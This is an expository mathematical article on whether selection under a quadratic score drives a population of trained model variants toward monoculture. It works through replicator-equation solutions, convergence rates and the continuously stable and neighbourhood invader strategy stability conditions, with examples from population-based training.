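# Does selection on a quadratic score drive a population of trained models toward monoculture? Continuous replicator dynamics and its limits

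## Populations of model variants and the replicator equation

Machine-learning developers often train many versions of a model, score them, and continue with copies of the best ones. Suppose 32 neural networks train in parallel on one task, each with its own learning rate, which controls how much a training step changes the network's weights (its internal numbers). At intervals, a program ranks the networks by score, replaces the worst eight with copies of the best eight, and slightly raises or lowers each copy's learning rate. Training then resumes until the next ranking. After a couple of hundred rounds, are the 32 networks all the same?

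That depends on what "the same" means, on the shape of the score, and on whether one network's score changes with what the other 31 are like. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, tracks the share of each type in a population when better-performing types multiply faster. For scores that are quadratic in some measurable property, it predicts exactly whether the population narrows to one type, splits into two, or stays spread out.

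### Copying, mutation and the score

The 32 networks are a simplified case of population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). In PBT, each network repeatedly trains for a while by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce error, and then receives a score. Once the network has trained long enough since its last change, an "exploit" rule compares it with the rest of the population and may replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better network. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that gradient descent does not change. An "explore" rule then alters the copied hyperparameters, typically multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and training continues.

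Under one exploit rule, truncation selection, a network in the bottom 20% by score copies the weights and hyperparameters of a network drawn at random from the top 20%. The opening example rounds the 20% to a quarter. Jaderberg and colleagues did train a population of 32 on English-to-German translation, but each network was compared with one randomly drawn rival and copied it only if a statistical test favoured the rival. Copying could happen every 2,000 steps in a run of 400,000, so each network had about 200 chances to copy.

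A *trait* is a measurable property x of a model variant that selection may act on, such as its learning rate or a chatbot's tendency to refuse requests. *Fitness* is the rate at which a variant gains share through copying, and here it comes from a score. *Mutation* is a random change to a copy, such as multiplying its learning rate by 1.2 or 0.8. The *support* is the set of trait values present at the start. Thirty-two networks start with at most 32 learning rates, and copying without mutation can remove values from that set but not add new ones.

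The score is usually a *proxy* for the value that the developer or user wants. In the translation runs it was BLEU, which measures how far a machine's wording overlaps with a human reference translation, whereas a reader wants a good translation. Gradient descent works on a third quantity, the training objective, and a toy problem in the same paper shows what selection can add to gradient descent. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but gradient descent can only climb 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. One network starts with (h₀, h₁) = (1, 0) and improves only θ₀; the other starts with (0, 1) and improves only θ₁. From θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9, each gets stuck at a score near 0.4. If the weaker network copies the better one every four iterations and perturbs its hyperparameters, the pair reaches the maximum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

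### Three meanings of monoculture

A monoculture is a population whose members are nearly the same in at least one of three ways. Members alike *by trait* have nearly equal values of x. Members alike *by descent* have weights that trace back to one initial network. Members alike *by behaviour* give nearly the same outputs to the same inputs.

A population can be a monoculture by trait without being one by descent or behaviour. For example, four networks trained from different random starting weights, all with a learning rate of 0.001, share a trait but have four separate lines of descent. Their behaviour may also differ. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of eight hyperparameter settings. The scores for a single setting varied from run to run because the starting weights and the order of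 the data differed.

If we copy one network's weights into all four places and multiply each learning rate twice by 1.2 or 0.8, the four networks share a single ancestor, but their learning rates can range from 0.00064 to 0.00144, more than a factor of two. Networks can also behave the same way without sharing an ancestor or settings. For example, two networks that answer every question on a test correctly give identical answers on that test.

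PBT normally copies weights and hyperparameters together, which pushes the population toward sameness in both traits and descent. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested copying each alone when training game-playing agents. Copying only the hyperparameters keeps each network's line of descent separate, while copying only the weights preserves the spread of hyperparameters. Copying both performed best, so a developer who cares only about the score has a reason to accept both pressures.

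The two pressures differ in whether their effects can be reversed. After the first round, 24 of the 32 founding networks still have a descendant, and that number can fall but never rise, because the loop never admits a new founder. But mutation can widen the range of learning rates again at every round. The spread of a trait therefore depends on the balance between selection and mutation, and the replicator equation describes the selection side.

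### From copying to an equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the equation from the simplest assumption about growth, that each type multiplies exponentially at a rate equal to its fitness. Take two types, A and B, with fitness f_A and f_B, and let s be A's share of the population. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄ = s·f_A + (1 − s)·f_B. A share is a ratio, and a ratio grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so

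ds/dt = s(f_A − f̄) = s(1 − s)(f_A − f_B).

Suppose eight of the 32 networks use a high learning rate and have fitness 1.0, while the other 24 use a low one and have fitness 0.6. Mean fitness is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. The high type's share therefore grows at 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 per unit of time, and the low type's share shrinks at 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. If the fitnesses stay fixed, the ratio of the high type's share to the low type's grows by a factor of e^0.4 per unit of time. The high type passes one half after about 2.7 units and 99% after about 14.2, but never reaches 100%.

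In this formula and everything that follows, a type with share zero stays at zero, however high its fitness would be, and only differences in fitness affect how the shares change. For example, adding 10 to both types' fitness leaves the shares moving exactly as before.

The replicator equation is also an idealisation. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, shares change smoothly only if the population is infinitely large, or if s stands for an average over many repetitions of the same process. With 32 networks, shares change in steps of 1/32, and the direction of each step depends partly on chance.

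A learning rate can take any value in a range, so a list of shares has to give way to a density p(x). The share of the population with traits in a thin slice of width dx around x is p(x)dx. Each slice behaves like one type in the argument above, which gives the replicator equation on a continuous trait space:

∂p(x)/∂t = p(x)[f(x) − f̄], with f̄ = ∫ f(x)p(x)dx.

The density rises wherever fitness exceeds the population mean and falls wherever fitness is below it. These changes cancel over all x, so the shares still add up to one. Oechssler and Riedel (1998), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces*, write the density at a later time as the initial density multiplied by the exponential of the excess fitness that x has accumulated since the start. Because an exponential is never zero, selection never completely removes a trait value in finite time. It also cannot create one, because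 a density that starts at zero stays at zero. Hingu, Mallikarjuna Rao and Shaiju stress in *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (2016) that selection can only change the frequencies of strategies present at the outset. If the best learning rate lies outside the initial range, copying alone will not find it. Mutation needs an extra term, which Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) supply for PBT in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*.

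### What it means for a density to shrink to a point

If a trait follows a bell curve in a population, the curve grows taller as it narrows. As the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the height at the centre rises from about 4 to 40 to 400, while the area underneath stays at one. The limit is a Dirac delta, which puts all the mass at one trait value and is not an ordinary function. It represents a monomorphic population, in which every member has the same trait value. *Evolutionary Game Theory on Measure Spaces* (2012) describes a model in which smooth densities converge to a Dirac delta at the fittest class, which is outside the set of functions the model allows. For this reason, mathematicians usually treat the population as a probability measure, which assigns a share of the population to every set of trait values and can represent both densities and point masses.

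How close a narrow population is to a single-type one depends on how distance is measured. Oechssler and Riedel work mainly with the variational norm, a strict measure that compares the shares two populations assign to every possible set of traits, including single points. They justify it on evolutionary grounds, arguing that every member has to mutate to turn one single-type population into another, even if the two trait values are very close. But a smooth density puts zero share on any exact value, so under this norm it stays at the maximum distance from a point mass however narrow it gets. Oechssler and Riedel concede that convergence in this sense is mostly too much to hope for.

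Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species*, prefer the weak topology, under which two single-type populations are close whenever their trait values are close. A population converges to a point x* in this sense if, for any tolerance, the share of the population within that tolerance of x* approaches one. This suits networks better, since learning rates of 0.00100 and 0.00101 are hardly different designs. Any claim of monoculture by trait then depends on a tolerance, even if the claim doesn't state one.

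### The quadratic payoff

So far f(x) could be anything. To allow for one variant's success depending on the others, game theorists start from a payoff π(x,y), what a variant with trait x earns when it meets one with trait y, and take fitness to be the average payoff over the population. Cressman and Hofbauer (2004), in *Measure Dynamics on a One-Dimensional Continuous Trait Space*, study the quadratic case,

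π(x,y) = ax² + bxy + dx + terms in y alone.

The terms in y alone pay every variant the same amount, so they drop out of the shares. Averaging the rest over a population with mean trait m gives the fitness

f(x) = ax² + (bm + d)x + constant.

The other variants enter only through m. How widely they spread around that mean makes no difference to which variant does better than which.

The coefficient a is the curvature. If a is negative, the payoff has a peak, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from it. With a = −1, a variant 0.5 away from the peak loses 0.25 and a variant 1 away loses 1. If a is positive, the payoff has a trough, and variants at the extremes do best.

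The coefficient d is a constant push toward higher x (or lower x, if d is negative), regardless of the rest of the population.

The coefficient b measures frequency dependence, the effect of the population's mean trait on a variant's fitness. Let x be the formality of a chatbot's style, with zero as neutral and casual styles negative. If b is positive, a formal style scores higher as the average chatbot becomes more formal, perhaps because users have come to expect formality. If b is negative, a casual style gains when the average chatbot is formal. When b = 0, a variant's score does not depend on the other variants.

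When b is not zero, the fitness peak depends on the population mean m. With a = −1, d = 2 and b = 0, fitness peaks at x = 1. With b = 0.5, the peak is at 1 + 0.25m, which is 1 for a population with mean 0 and 1.25 for a population with mean 1. As the mean rises toward the peak, the peak rises too, and they coincide at 4/3. In general, the mean and the peak coincide at the *singular point* x* = −d/(2a + b), the trait value at which the fitness slope is zero for a tight cluster of variants. The sign of 2a + b determines whether a tight cluster nearby moves toward that point, and the sign of a determines whether it stays together there.

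A quadratic approximates any smooth fitness function near a peak in the interior of the trait range. The slope is zero at the peak, so the first term of the Taylor expansion (an approximation by successive powers of the distance from the peak) that distinguishes one variant from another is the squared one. Its coefficient, a, is half the second derivative at the peak. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel derive their quadratic payoff in the same way, by expanding a general π(x,y) in both variables. The argument fails where the best value lies at the edge of the allowed range or where the peak has a corner, and by itself it does not establish how far from the peak the approximation holds.

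Lourie and colleagues answer that last point for hyperparameters. They trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings in each of three scenarios: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a language classifier, and training an image classifier. If the average score is quadratic near its best value, and differences between repeated runs add bell-shaped noise, then the best scores of a random search should follow a particular distribution. The scores followed it closely over a region covering a third to a half of the search space. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment tested the distribution of scores and did not map the surface itself. It also applies only to a fixed score. Each model was trained and scored alone, so the experiment could not detect a nonzero b. And at the peak of a fixed score, a cannot be positive, so a population that selection drives to the extremes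 must get its positive curvature from another source.

### Origins, and two places to apply it

Taylor and Jonker wrote the equation for a finite list of strategies to model animal conflict, though population geneticists had long used equations of the same form. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983. Immanuel Bomze and Benedikt Pötscher began extending it to continuous traits in 1989, and Bomze continued that work in *Dynamical aspects of evolutionary stability* (1990). Oechssler and Riedel then proved that the equation has a unique solution whenever the payoff is bounded. A quadratic payoff is bounded if the range of traits is bounded.

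Taylor and Jonker allowed for two ways a type can grow. Individuals may leave offspring of their own type, or they may switch to a type that is doing well. Training runs such as PBT work the first way, since the program copies networks. The market for deployed models works largely the second way. When a company moves its customer service from one chatbot to another, both models' shares of use change without anyone copying weights.

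## How a fixed quadratic score shrinks a population to one point

If a developer gives every network the same test and scores each one independently of the others, b is zero. Fitness is then f(x) = ax² + dx plus a constant, and this function stays the same for the whole run. If a is negative, the score peaks at the singular point x* = −d/(2a), and the replicator equation has an exact solution that gives both the end state and how fast the population approaches it.

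### The exact solution

Dividing both sides of the replicator equation by p(x) turns the left side into the rate of change of a logarithm:

∂ ln p(x,t)/∂t = f(x) − f̄(t).

Between time 0 and time t, the logarithm of the density at x therefore gains t·f(x) and loses the accumulated mean fitness. That loss is the same for every x, so it only rescales the density to keep the total share at one. Writing p₀ for the initial density,

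p(x,t) = p₀(x)·exp(t·f(x)) / ∫ p₀(z)·exp(t·f(z)) dz.

In *Dynamics of Strategy Distribution in a One-Dimensional Continuous Trait Space*, Karev (2020) derives this formula for any payoff that splits into a part depending on x and a part depending on y. The argument does not require f to be quadratic.

The formula also implies that the ratio of the density at any trait value x to the density at any other value y is multiplied by exp(t[f(x) − f(y)]) over time t, whatever other types the population contains.

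The result does not require continuous time either. Suppose copying happens in rounds, and each round multiplies the share of trait x by exp(h·f(x)) before rescaling. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) shows that such rounds approach the continuous equation as h shrinks. For a fixed score, the two agree exactly at the end of every round, because n rounds multiply the share by exp(nh·f(x)) before rescaling, as the continuous equation does over time nh.

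### A bell curve closing in on the peak

Take a population whose trait follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean m₀ and variance V₀. With a negative, fitness is −|a|(x − x*)² plus a constant, and the exponent of the density at time t is

−(x − m₀)²/(2V₀) − |a|t(x − x*)².

The sum of two quadratics is a quadratic, so the population remains normal. The coefficient of x² gives the new variance: its inverse is 1/V₀ + 2|a|t, which grows by the same amount in every unit of time. Completing the square gives the new mean. The results are

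V(t) = V₀/(1 + 2|a|V₀t),

m(t) − x* = (m₀ − x*)/(1 + 2|a|V₀t).

For a = −1, V₀ = 1, m₀ = 2 and x* = 0, the variance at time t is 1/(1 + 2t) and the mean is 2/(1 + 2t). At t = 10 the variance is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the mean is 2/21, or about 0.095.

| Time | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
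| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00050 | 0.022 |

The mean and the variance both fall roughly as 1/t, but the standard deviation, a member's typical distance from the mean, falls only as 1/√t. Late in the run, the average trait is almost exactly at the optimum while individual members still differ visibly. How soon the population counts as a monoculture by trait therefore depends heavily on the tolerance. In the example, 95% of the population lies within 0.1 of the optimum after about 194 units of time, but within 0.01 only after about 19,200.

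The initial variance V₀ soon has little effect. If V₀ had been 100 instead of 1, the variance at t = 10 would have been 0.050 instead of 0.048. When t is large, V is close to 1/(2|a|t) for any normal initial distribution.

Pathiraja and Wacker connect the solution to Bayesian statistics, where a prior distribution describes beliefs before seeing data and a posterior describes beliefs afterwards. The initial population corresponds to the prior, and the population at a later time corresponds to the posterior. Each unit of time has the same effect as one more measurement of the best trait that gives exactly x*, with error variance 1/(2|a|). The 1/t law is therefore the usual rule that the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of measurements.

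### Why the approach slows down

The population converges more slowly than exponentially, even though the better of any two types outgrows the worse exponentially, because the rate of that growth depends on the gap in score, and the gaps are tiny near a smooth peak. With f(x) = −x², the ratio of a variant at x = 1 to a variant at 0 falls by a factor of 100 in 4.6 units of time. The same drop takes 460 units for a variant at 0.1 and 46,000 for one at 0.01.

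The same slowdown appears in the rates of change. Cressman and Hofbauer derive equations for the mean and variance of a normal population, which for b = 0 become

dV/dt = 2aV², dm/dt = 2aV(m − x*).

The speed of the mean is the variance multiplied by the slope of the fitness function at the mean. As the variance shrinks, the mean slows even if it has not reached the optimum. Halving the variance also cuts its own rate of loss to a quarter. In the example, the variance takes 0.5 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.5, another 1 unit to reach 0.25, and another 2 to reach 0.125.

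If the variance stayed at 1, the mean would instead approach the optimum exponentially. Its distance from the optimum would be 2·exp(−2t), or about four billionths at t = 10. Mutation can maintain the variance, but it also keeps the population from settling on a single value.

Optimisation methods that resemble selection have the same weakness. Natural evolution strategies draw candidate solutions from a bell curve and adjust the curve to favour better scores. Beyer's *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* derives and solves exact differential equations for these methods on quadratic functions. When they optimise the expected score itself, they converge sublinearly, meaning more slowly than any exponential. Selection by rank, as in PBT, can avoid this slowdown because it can still pick the top fifth of a population however close the scores are.

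The 1/t law also assumes an unlimited supply of types ever closer to the peak, which a population of 32 networks does not have. Suppose the networks' traits start evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with f(x) = −x². The best two are at −1/31 and 1/31, about 0.03 either side of the peak, and the next best pair scores 0.0083 lower. Relative to the best two, the share of every other type falls at least as fast as exp(−0.0083t). At t = 1,000, the other 30 types together hold about 0.02% of the population, and the best two, which have equal scores, split the rest equally.

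### A population that has narrowed adapts slowly

The formula for V(t) contains neither m₀ nor x*, so a population narrows at the same speed whether it is at the optimum or far from it. Lost variation is therefore not evidence that the search has succeeded.

The loss of variance slows adaptation if the target moves. Suppose the developer in the worked example changes the test at t = 10, and the optimum jumps from 0 to 1. The mean is then at 0.095, about 0.9 from the new optimum, and takes another 84.5 units of time to come within 0.1 of it. A population at the same distance with the original variance of 1 would take 4. The narrowed population takes 21 times as long because its variance is 1/21 as large.

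Pathiraja and Wacker solve the general case in which the optimum moves over time and a variant's fitness does not depend on the other variants. Without mutation, the mean approaches the average of the positions the optimum has held since the start. If the optimum moves at a steady speed, the mean follows at half that speed and keeps falling further behind. If the optimum swings back and forth, the mean settles at the centre of the swing.

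### Starting distributions other than the bell curve

A developer who picks initial learning rates at random from a range does not start with a bell curve. Karev works out several other starting distributions. He writes the quadratic term as −ax², so a positive a there is a negative a here, and he uses c for the coefficient called d here.

If the population starts uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], its density at any later time t is proportional to exp(−|a|t(x − x*)²) on that range and zero elsewhere. This is a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the ends of the range. A population that starts with a truncated normal distribution also stays truncated normal.

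A population that starts with an exponential density, proportional to exp(−νx) for x ≥ 0, becomes a normal distribution cut off at zero. Before the cutoff is applied, the normal curve has variance 1/(2|a|t), and its centre, x* − ν/(2|a|t), moves toward x* as t grows. With a = −1, d = 2 and ν = 1, the optimum x* is 1, and the centre is 0.5 at t = 1 and 0.95 at t = 10.

In this example, the population's mean trait starts at the optimum, 1, falls to about 0.79 by t = 1, and then rises back toward 1. It falls at first because the exponential distribution has a long right tail, which selection removes first. A developer who watched only the mean trait would think that selection was pushing the population away from the optimum. Mean fitness, by contrast, never falls under a fixed score, because its rate of change equals the variance of fitness in the population, which is never negative.

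In all these cases the result is exactly normal or truncated normal because the logarithm of the initial density is a constant, a straight line or a parabola, and adding the parabola t·f(x) keeps the logarithm in that family. An initial density with two humps would not become exactly normal at any finite time. But its contribution to the logarithm stays fixed while that of selection grows with t, so any smooth initial density that is positive around x* ends as a narrow peak close to a bell curve. Gorban, in *Selection theorem for systems with inheritance*, finds the same narrow, almost Gaussian peaks in a much wider class of models.

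### When the best value is missing at the start

Without mutation, a population whose initial support excludes x* ends up, according to Gorban, where fitness is highest within that support. Cressman and Hofbauer credit Bomze with an earlier proof of convergence for payoffs that depend only on x. Ackleh, Cleveland and Thieme (2014), in *Selection-Mutation Differential Equations*, extend the result to populations whose total size changes through births and deaths. In their model, the fittest type is the one that could sustain the largest population on its own, and under pure selection the population converges to that type if the initial support contains it.

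Let the initial traits be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the score be −(x − 2)², which peaks at x = 2. The population concentrates near x = 1, the best trait available, and its mean reaches 0.954 by t = 10. Because the score is still steep at this edge, the standard deviation falls as 1/t, faster than the 1/√t rate around an interior peak. The population becomes a monoculture with a score near −1, although a trait of x = 2 would score 0.

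An exponential starting distribution has support [0, ∞), so when b = 0 the population concentrates at x* only if x* is zero or positive. If x* is negative, the population concentrates at 0. Karev's proposition that the population always concentrates at the singular point, which is x* when b = 0, therefore needs a correction.

A gap in the middle of the support has a similar effect. With the peak at 0 and initial traits covering [−2, −1] and [1.5, 3], the population ends at −1, the value nearest the peak. If the second range starts at 1 instead, −1 and 1 score equally well, and both survive.

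### When the score rewards extremes

When a is positive, the variance grows. Cressman and Hofbauer show that the variance of a normal population on the whole real line becomes infinite in finite time. With a = 1 and V₀ = 1, the variance V₀/(1 − 2aV₀t) becomes infinite at t = 0.5. Real traits have limits, and on a bounded range the variance stays finite and the population moves to the ends.

A fixed quadratic score can produce a dimorphic population. If the population starts uniform on [−1, 1] with a = 1 and d = 0, its density at time t is proportional to exp(tx²), which is U-shaped and symmetric. By t = 10 about 83% of the population lies within 0.1 of an end, and in the limit half is at −1 and half at 1.

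But it depends on d being exactly zero. The scores at the two ends are a + d and a − d, so the curvature cancels from the comparison. From a uniform start, the ratio of the density at 1 to the density at −1 is

p(1,t)/p(−1,t) = exp(2dt).

The right end takes over if d is positive, and the left end if d is negative. With d = 0.1, the ratio is 7.4 at t = 10, and the right-hand side of the U holds about 87% of the population. That share reaches 99% at about t = 24. A larger a pushes the population to the ends faster but does not keep both ends occupied.

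When d is small, this outcome can take a long time to become apparent. With d = 0.01, the split is only about 60 to 40 at t = 20, and the larger group does not reach 99% until about t = 230. A developer who stopped the run at t = 20 would see two well-separated groups and might mistake them for a stable pair of designs.

Karev concludes that a positive quadratic term on a bounded range can lead to a dimorphic population. But the U-shaped examples in Karev's paper all have a negative b, so their fitness depends on the population's mean trait. They do not show that positive curvature alone can sustain two types.

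### Why ties are fragile

Even when d is exactly zero, selection does not restore an even split, because both ends have the same fitness and selection leaves their relative shares unchanged. If an outside event changed the split from 50:50 to 60:40, it would stay at 60:40. If the initial density at 1 were twice the density at −1, the final split would be two to one. The proportions depend on how the population started, so they are not evidence that either design is better.

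The tie between the two best of the 32 evenly spaced networks breaks just as easily. Moving the peak from 0 to 0.001 gives the network at 1/31 an advantage of about 0.00013. That network eventually takes over, but it needs about 36,000 units of time to reach 99% of the population. The two traits differ by 0.065, so under a tolerance of 0.1 the population was already a monoculture before the tie broke.

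Gorban bases a general argument on this fragility. If a function has several equal highest points, selection may leave several types. But an arbitrarily small change, such as adding a tiny bump centred on one of the tied points, breaks the tie. Since measured growth rates fluctuate and every model has some error, Gorban argues that exact ties are not a realistic basis for predicting diversity.

An example from Ackleh and colleagues gives a reason not to dismiss ties altogether. Each type has a birth rate and a death rate, and only their ratio determines its fitness. If the available types include a whole line of pairs with the same best ratio, all the types on that line are equally fit, and the tie comes from the structure of the problem. With a single trait and a quadratic score, however, at most two types can tie for best, because a quadratic with nonzero curvature takes any given value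 at no more than two points.

Gorban's analysis also identifies a possible source of lasting coexistence. As d varies from negative to positive, the best end switches from −1 to 1, and the two ends tie at the switch. A small disturbance can shift the value of d at which the tie occurs, but it cannot remove the tie from this family of scores. Two types can therefore coexist robustly if some process keeps adjusting the score toward the switching point. Under a fixed score, d is constant, so one end wins unless d is exactly at the switching point. When b is not zero, the slope is bm + d, which changes with the population's mean.

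## When fitness depends on the other variants: one type or two

Under a fixed score with positive curvature, the two ends of the trait range tie only when d is exactly zero. With frequency dependence, they can also tie when d is not zero. On the range [−1, 1], a variant at the right end outscores one at the left end by 2(bm + d), where m is the population's mean trait. Let a = 1, b = −10 and d = 1. The right end then leads by 22 when every member is at the left end (m = −1) and trails by 18 when every member is at the right end (m = 1). The two ends tie when m = 0.1, with 55% of the population at the right end and 45% at the left.

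The population returns to this split after a disturbance. If the right-hand share rises to 65%, the mean rises to 0.3 and the right end's fitness falls 4 below the left end's. The right-hand share then falls back toward 55%, and the remaining gap shrinks about tenfold every quarter of a unit of time. Changing d no longer eliminates either type; with d = 2, the shares settle at 60% and 40%. The case d = 1, from a uniform start, is one of Karev's U-shaped examples.

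### The seven cases

A negative b pushes a two-ended population toward the tie, and a positive b pushes it away. Cressman and Hofbauer worked out the result for every combination of a and b, apart from a few borderline values, on a bounded range with x* inside it. If we measure traits from x*, fitness becomes

f(x) = a(x − x*)² + b(m − x*)(x − x*) + constant,

so d matters only through the position of x* within the range.

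| Curvature | Condition | End state | Starts that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < 0 | a + b < 0 | One type, at x* | Any whose support contains x* |
| a < 0 | 2a + b < 0 ≤ a + b | One type, at x* | Any whose support is an interval containing x* |
| a < 0 | 2a + b = 0 | One type, anywhere | The start decides where |
| a < 0 | 2a + b > 0 | One type, at an end | The start decides which end |
| a > 0 | 2a + b < 0 | Two types, one at each end | Any whose support contains both ends |
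| a > 0 | b < 0 ≤ 2a + b | Two types at the ends, or one type at one end | Any whose support contains both ends |
| a > 0 | b > 0 | One type, at an end | The start usually decides which end |

A fixed score with a peak belongs in the first row, because a + b equals a when b = 0.

### A quantity that only rises

Cressman and Hofbauer choose the payoff's terms in y alone, which do not affect the shares, so that two variants earn the same amount when they meet. The mean of this adjusted payoff over the population is

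Φ = 2aV + (2a + b)(m − x*)²,

where V is the variance of the trait. Selection can only raise Φ. It rises at twice the variance of fitness, and it stops only when all the types present have the same fitness.

If a is negative, spread lowers Φ, so the peaks of Φ are single-type populations. When 2a + b is negative, the highest peak is at x*. When 2a + b is zero, every single-type population has the same Φ, and when it is positive, the peaks are at the two ends of the range.

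If a is positive, spread raises Φ. For a given mean, the spread is greatest when every member is at one end of the range or the other, so only mixtures of the two ends need comparing. As the mean of such a mixture moves across the range, Φ traces a parabola with leading coefficient b. If b is negative, the parabola has a single peak. The population keeps both end types if that peak lies inside the range, and only one of them otherwise. If b is positive, the parabola opens upward, and its highest points are at the ends of the range.

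Φ differs from the average score that a developer would see, and it can rise while that average falls. Suppose the payoff is −x² + 1.5xy, so that x* = 0. Each variant scores 0.5 when all are at 1, and 0 when all are at 0. A population that starts as a tight cluster at 1, with a few variants at every trait value down to 0, ends at 0. Its average score falls from 0.5 to 0, which could never happen under a fixed score, while Φ rises from −0.5 to 0. At each step the variants slightly closer to 0 outscore the rest, but their success lowers the mean trait, which reduces every variant's score.

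### What makes x* attract the population

A negative a means that once the whole population is at x*, any single variant elsewhere scores less. This would guarantee that the population returns to x* after a small disturbance if there were finitely many types, but it doesn't on a continuous trait space. *Dynamic Stability of the Replicator Equation with Continuous Strategy Space* (Cressman, 2004) discusses a counterexample by Oechssler and Riedel with payoff −x² + 4xy. A lone deviant from a population at x* = 0 always scores less than the rest. But if the whole population shifts to 0.1, the fitness peak moves to 0.2, and the population moves toward it, away from zero.

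A second condition, 2a + b < 0, rules this out. In a tight cluster at y, the slope of fitness is (2a + b)(y − x*), so under this condition variants slightly closer to x* are fitter than the cluster. A trait that meets both conditions, a < 0 and 2a + b < 0, is a *continuously stable strategy* (CSS), a concept that Ilan Eshel introduced in 1983. Cressman and Hofbauer prove that a CSS attracts every initial distribution whose support is an interval containing it, and that a single-type population at any other interior point is unstable, apart from the borderline case 2a + b = 0.

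The CSS condition concerns small steps toward x*, whereas the *neighbourhood invader strategy* (NIS) condition concerns a direct jump to it. A trait meets the NIS condition if a few variants with that trait can invade a population at any nearby value y. In the quadratic case, a variant at x* outscores a population at y by −(a + b)(y − x*)², so the condition is a + b < 0. If a is also negative, then 2a + b is the sum of two negative terms, a and a + b, so the trait is a CSS. A CSS fails the NIS condition when |a| < b < 2|a|.

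Whether x* is stable also depends on how one measures the distance between populations. Cressman and Hofbauer show that under the strict variational norm, x* counts as stable whenever a is negative, even for a payoff like −x² + 4xy. Stability in this norm covers the appearance of a few stray variants but not a slight shift of the whole population. Such a shift is easy to imagine for chatbots, for example after a change to training data that they all share.

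### Two ways to prove convergence

When x* meets both the NIS condition and a < 0, Cressman and Hofbauer prove convergence with relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If a share q of the population has exactly the trait x*, the relative entropy between the end state and the current population is −ln q. It falls at the rate by which x* outscores the population average, which is

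−aV − (a + b)(m − x*)².

When a and a + b are both negative, this lead is positive until the variance is zero and the mean is at x*. Relative entropy cannot fall below zero, so the lead cannot stay above any fixed positive amount forever. A smooth starting density gives the exact point x* zero share, which would make −ln q infinite. The proof therefore replaces the point with a narrow distribution close to it.

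When a + b is positive, x* can score below the population average, and this argument fails. Cressman and Hofbauer instead eliminate traits in rounds. Let a = −1, b = 1.5 and x* = 0, with traits from −1 to 1. Fitness peaks at 0.75m, which always lies between −0.75 and 0.75 because m lies between −1 and 1. A variant at 0.9 therefore always scores less than one at 0.8, and the ratio of its share to the other's shrinks exponentially.

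The same reasoning removes every trait beyond 0.75 in either direction. Once those variants are rare, the mean is at most slightly more than 0.75 from zero, so the peak is at most slightly more than 0.56 from zero, and selection removes the traits beyond that. Each round cuts the surviving range by a quarter. After eight rounds, the surviving traits lie within about 0.1 of x*, and after sixteen, within about 0.01. Game theorists had long used this technique, the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, for games with finitely many options. Cressman and Hofbauer believed they were the first to use it for games with a continuum of options.

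### How gaps lead to the wrong monoculture

Each round of elimination needs variants slightly closer to x* to replace the ones it removes. If those variants are missing, the population can get stuck. Keep a = −1 and b = 1.5, but allow only two types, one at 0 and one at s. If q is the share at 0, then

dq/dt = q(1 − q)s²[bq − (a + b)].

The share at 0 grows only if q is above (a + b)/b, which is one third. In a population of 32 networks, the optimum takes over if at least eleven are there, but with ten the other type does. Bringing s closer to zero slows the takeover without changing the threshold.

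The moving fitness peak explains the threshold. When nearly all variants are at s, the peak is near 0.75s. A variant at 0.75s would be fitter than both types, and as it spread, the peak would move further toward zero. Without that variant, the only alternative to s is 0, which is on the other side of the peak and about three times as far from it.

The same obstacle shows up in Φ. With s = 1, Φ is −0.5 when all variants are at 1, about −0.67 when a third are at 0, and 0 when all are at 0. Selection cannot lower Φ, so it cannot move the population from 1 into that dip. With a full interval of traits, a tight cluster can move from 1 to 0 with Φ rising all the way.

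A fine grid of traits reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose 41 variants have traits evenly spaced from −1 to 1, 0.05 apart. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, a population concentrated at 0.05 stays there, because the peak at 0.0375 is closer to 0.05 than to 0. With b = 1.9, a population can stay at 0.45, nine steps from 0, because the peak is then at 0.4275, which is closer to 0.45 than to 0.40.

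Cressman and Hofbauer conclude that the gaps must shrink as traits approach x*. The CSS condition is the relevant one if the support has no gaps, but stability requires the stronger NIS condition if it may have them. Cressman and colleagues make the same distinction for several traits. When a developer tests a few widely spaced settings, the NIS condition applies unless mutation fills in the values between them.

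### From conformity to runaway

When 2a + b = 0 and x* exists, the symmetric payoff is a(x − y)². If a < 0, a variant's score depends only on how close it is to the others, and closer variants score higher. The population becomes a monoculture by trait, but a monoculture at any other trait value would score equally well, so the outcome does not show which design is best.

A normal population on the whole real line shows what happens on either side of this boundary. Cressman and Hofbauer reduce its evolution to two equations:

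dV/dt = 2aV², dm/dt = (2a + b)(m − x*)V.

The first does not contain b. Frequency dependence changes where the population goes but has no effect on how fast it narrows. For negative a, Karev gives the exact solution for the mean, which in the present notation is

m(t) − x* = (m₀ − x*)(1 + 2|a|V₀t)^(b/(2|a|) − 1).

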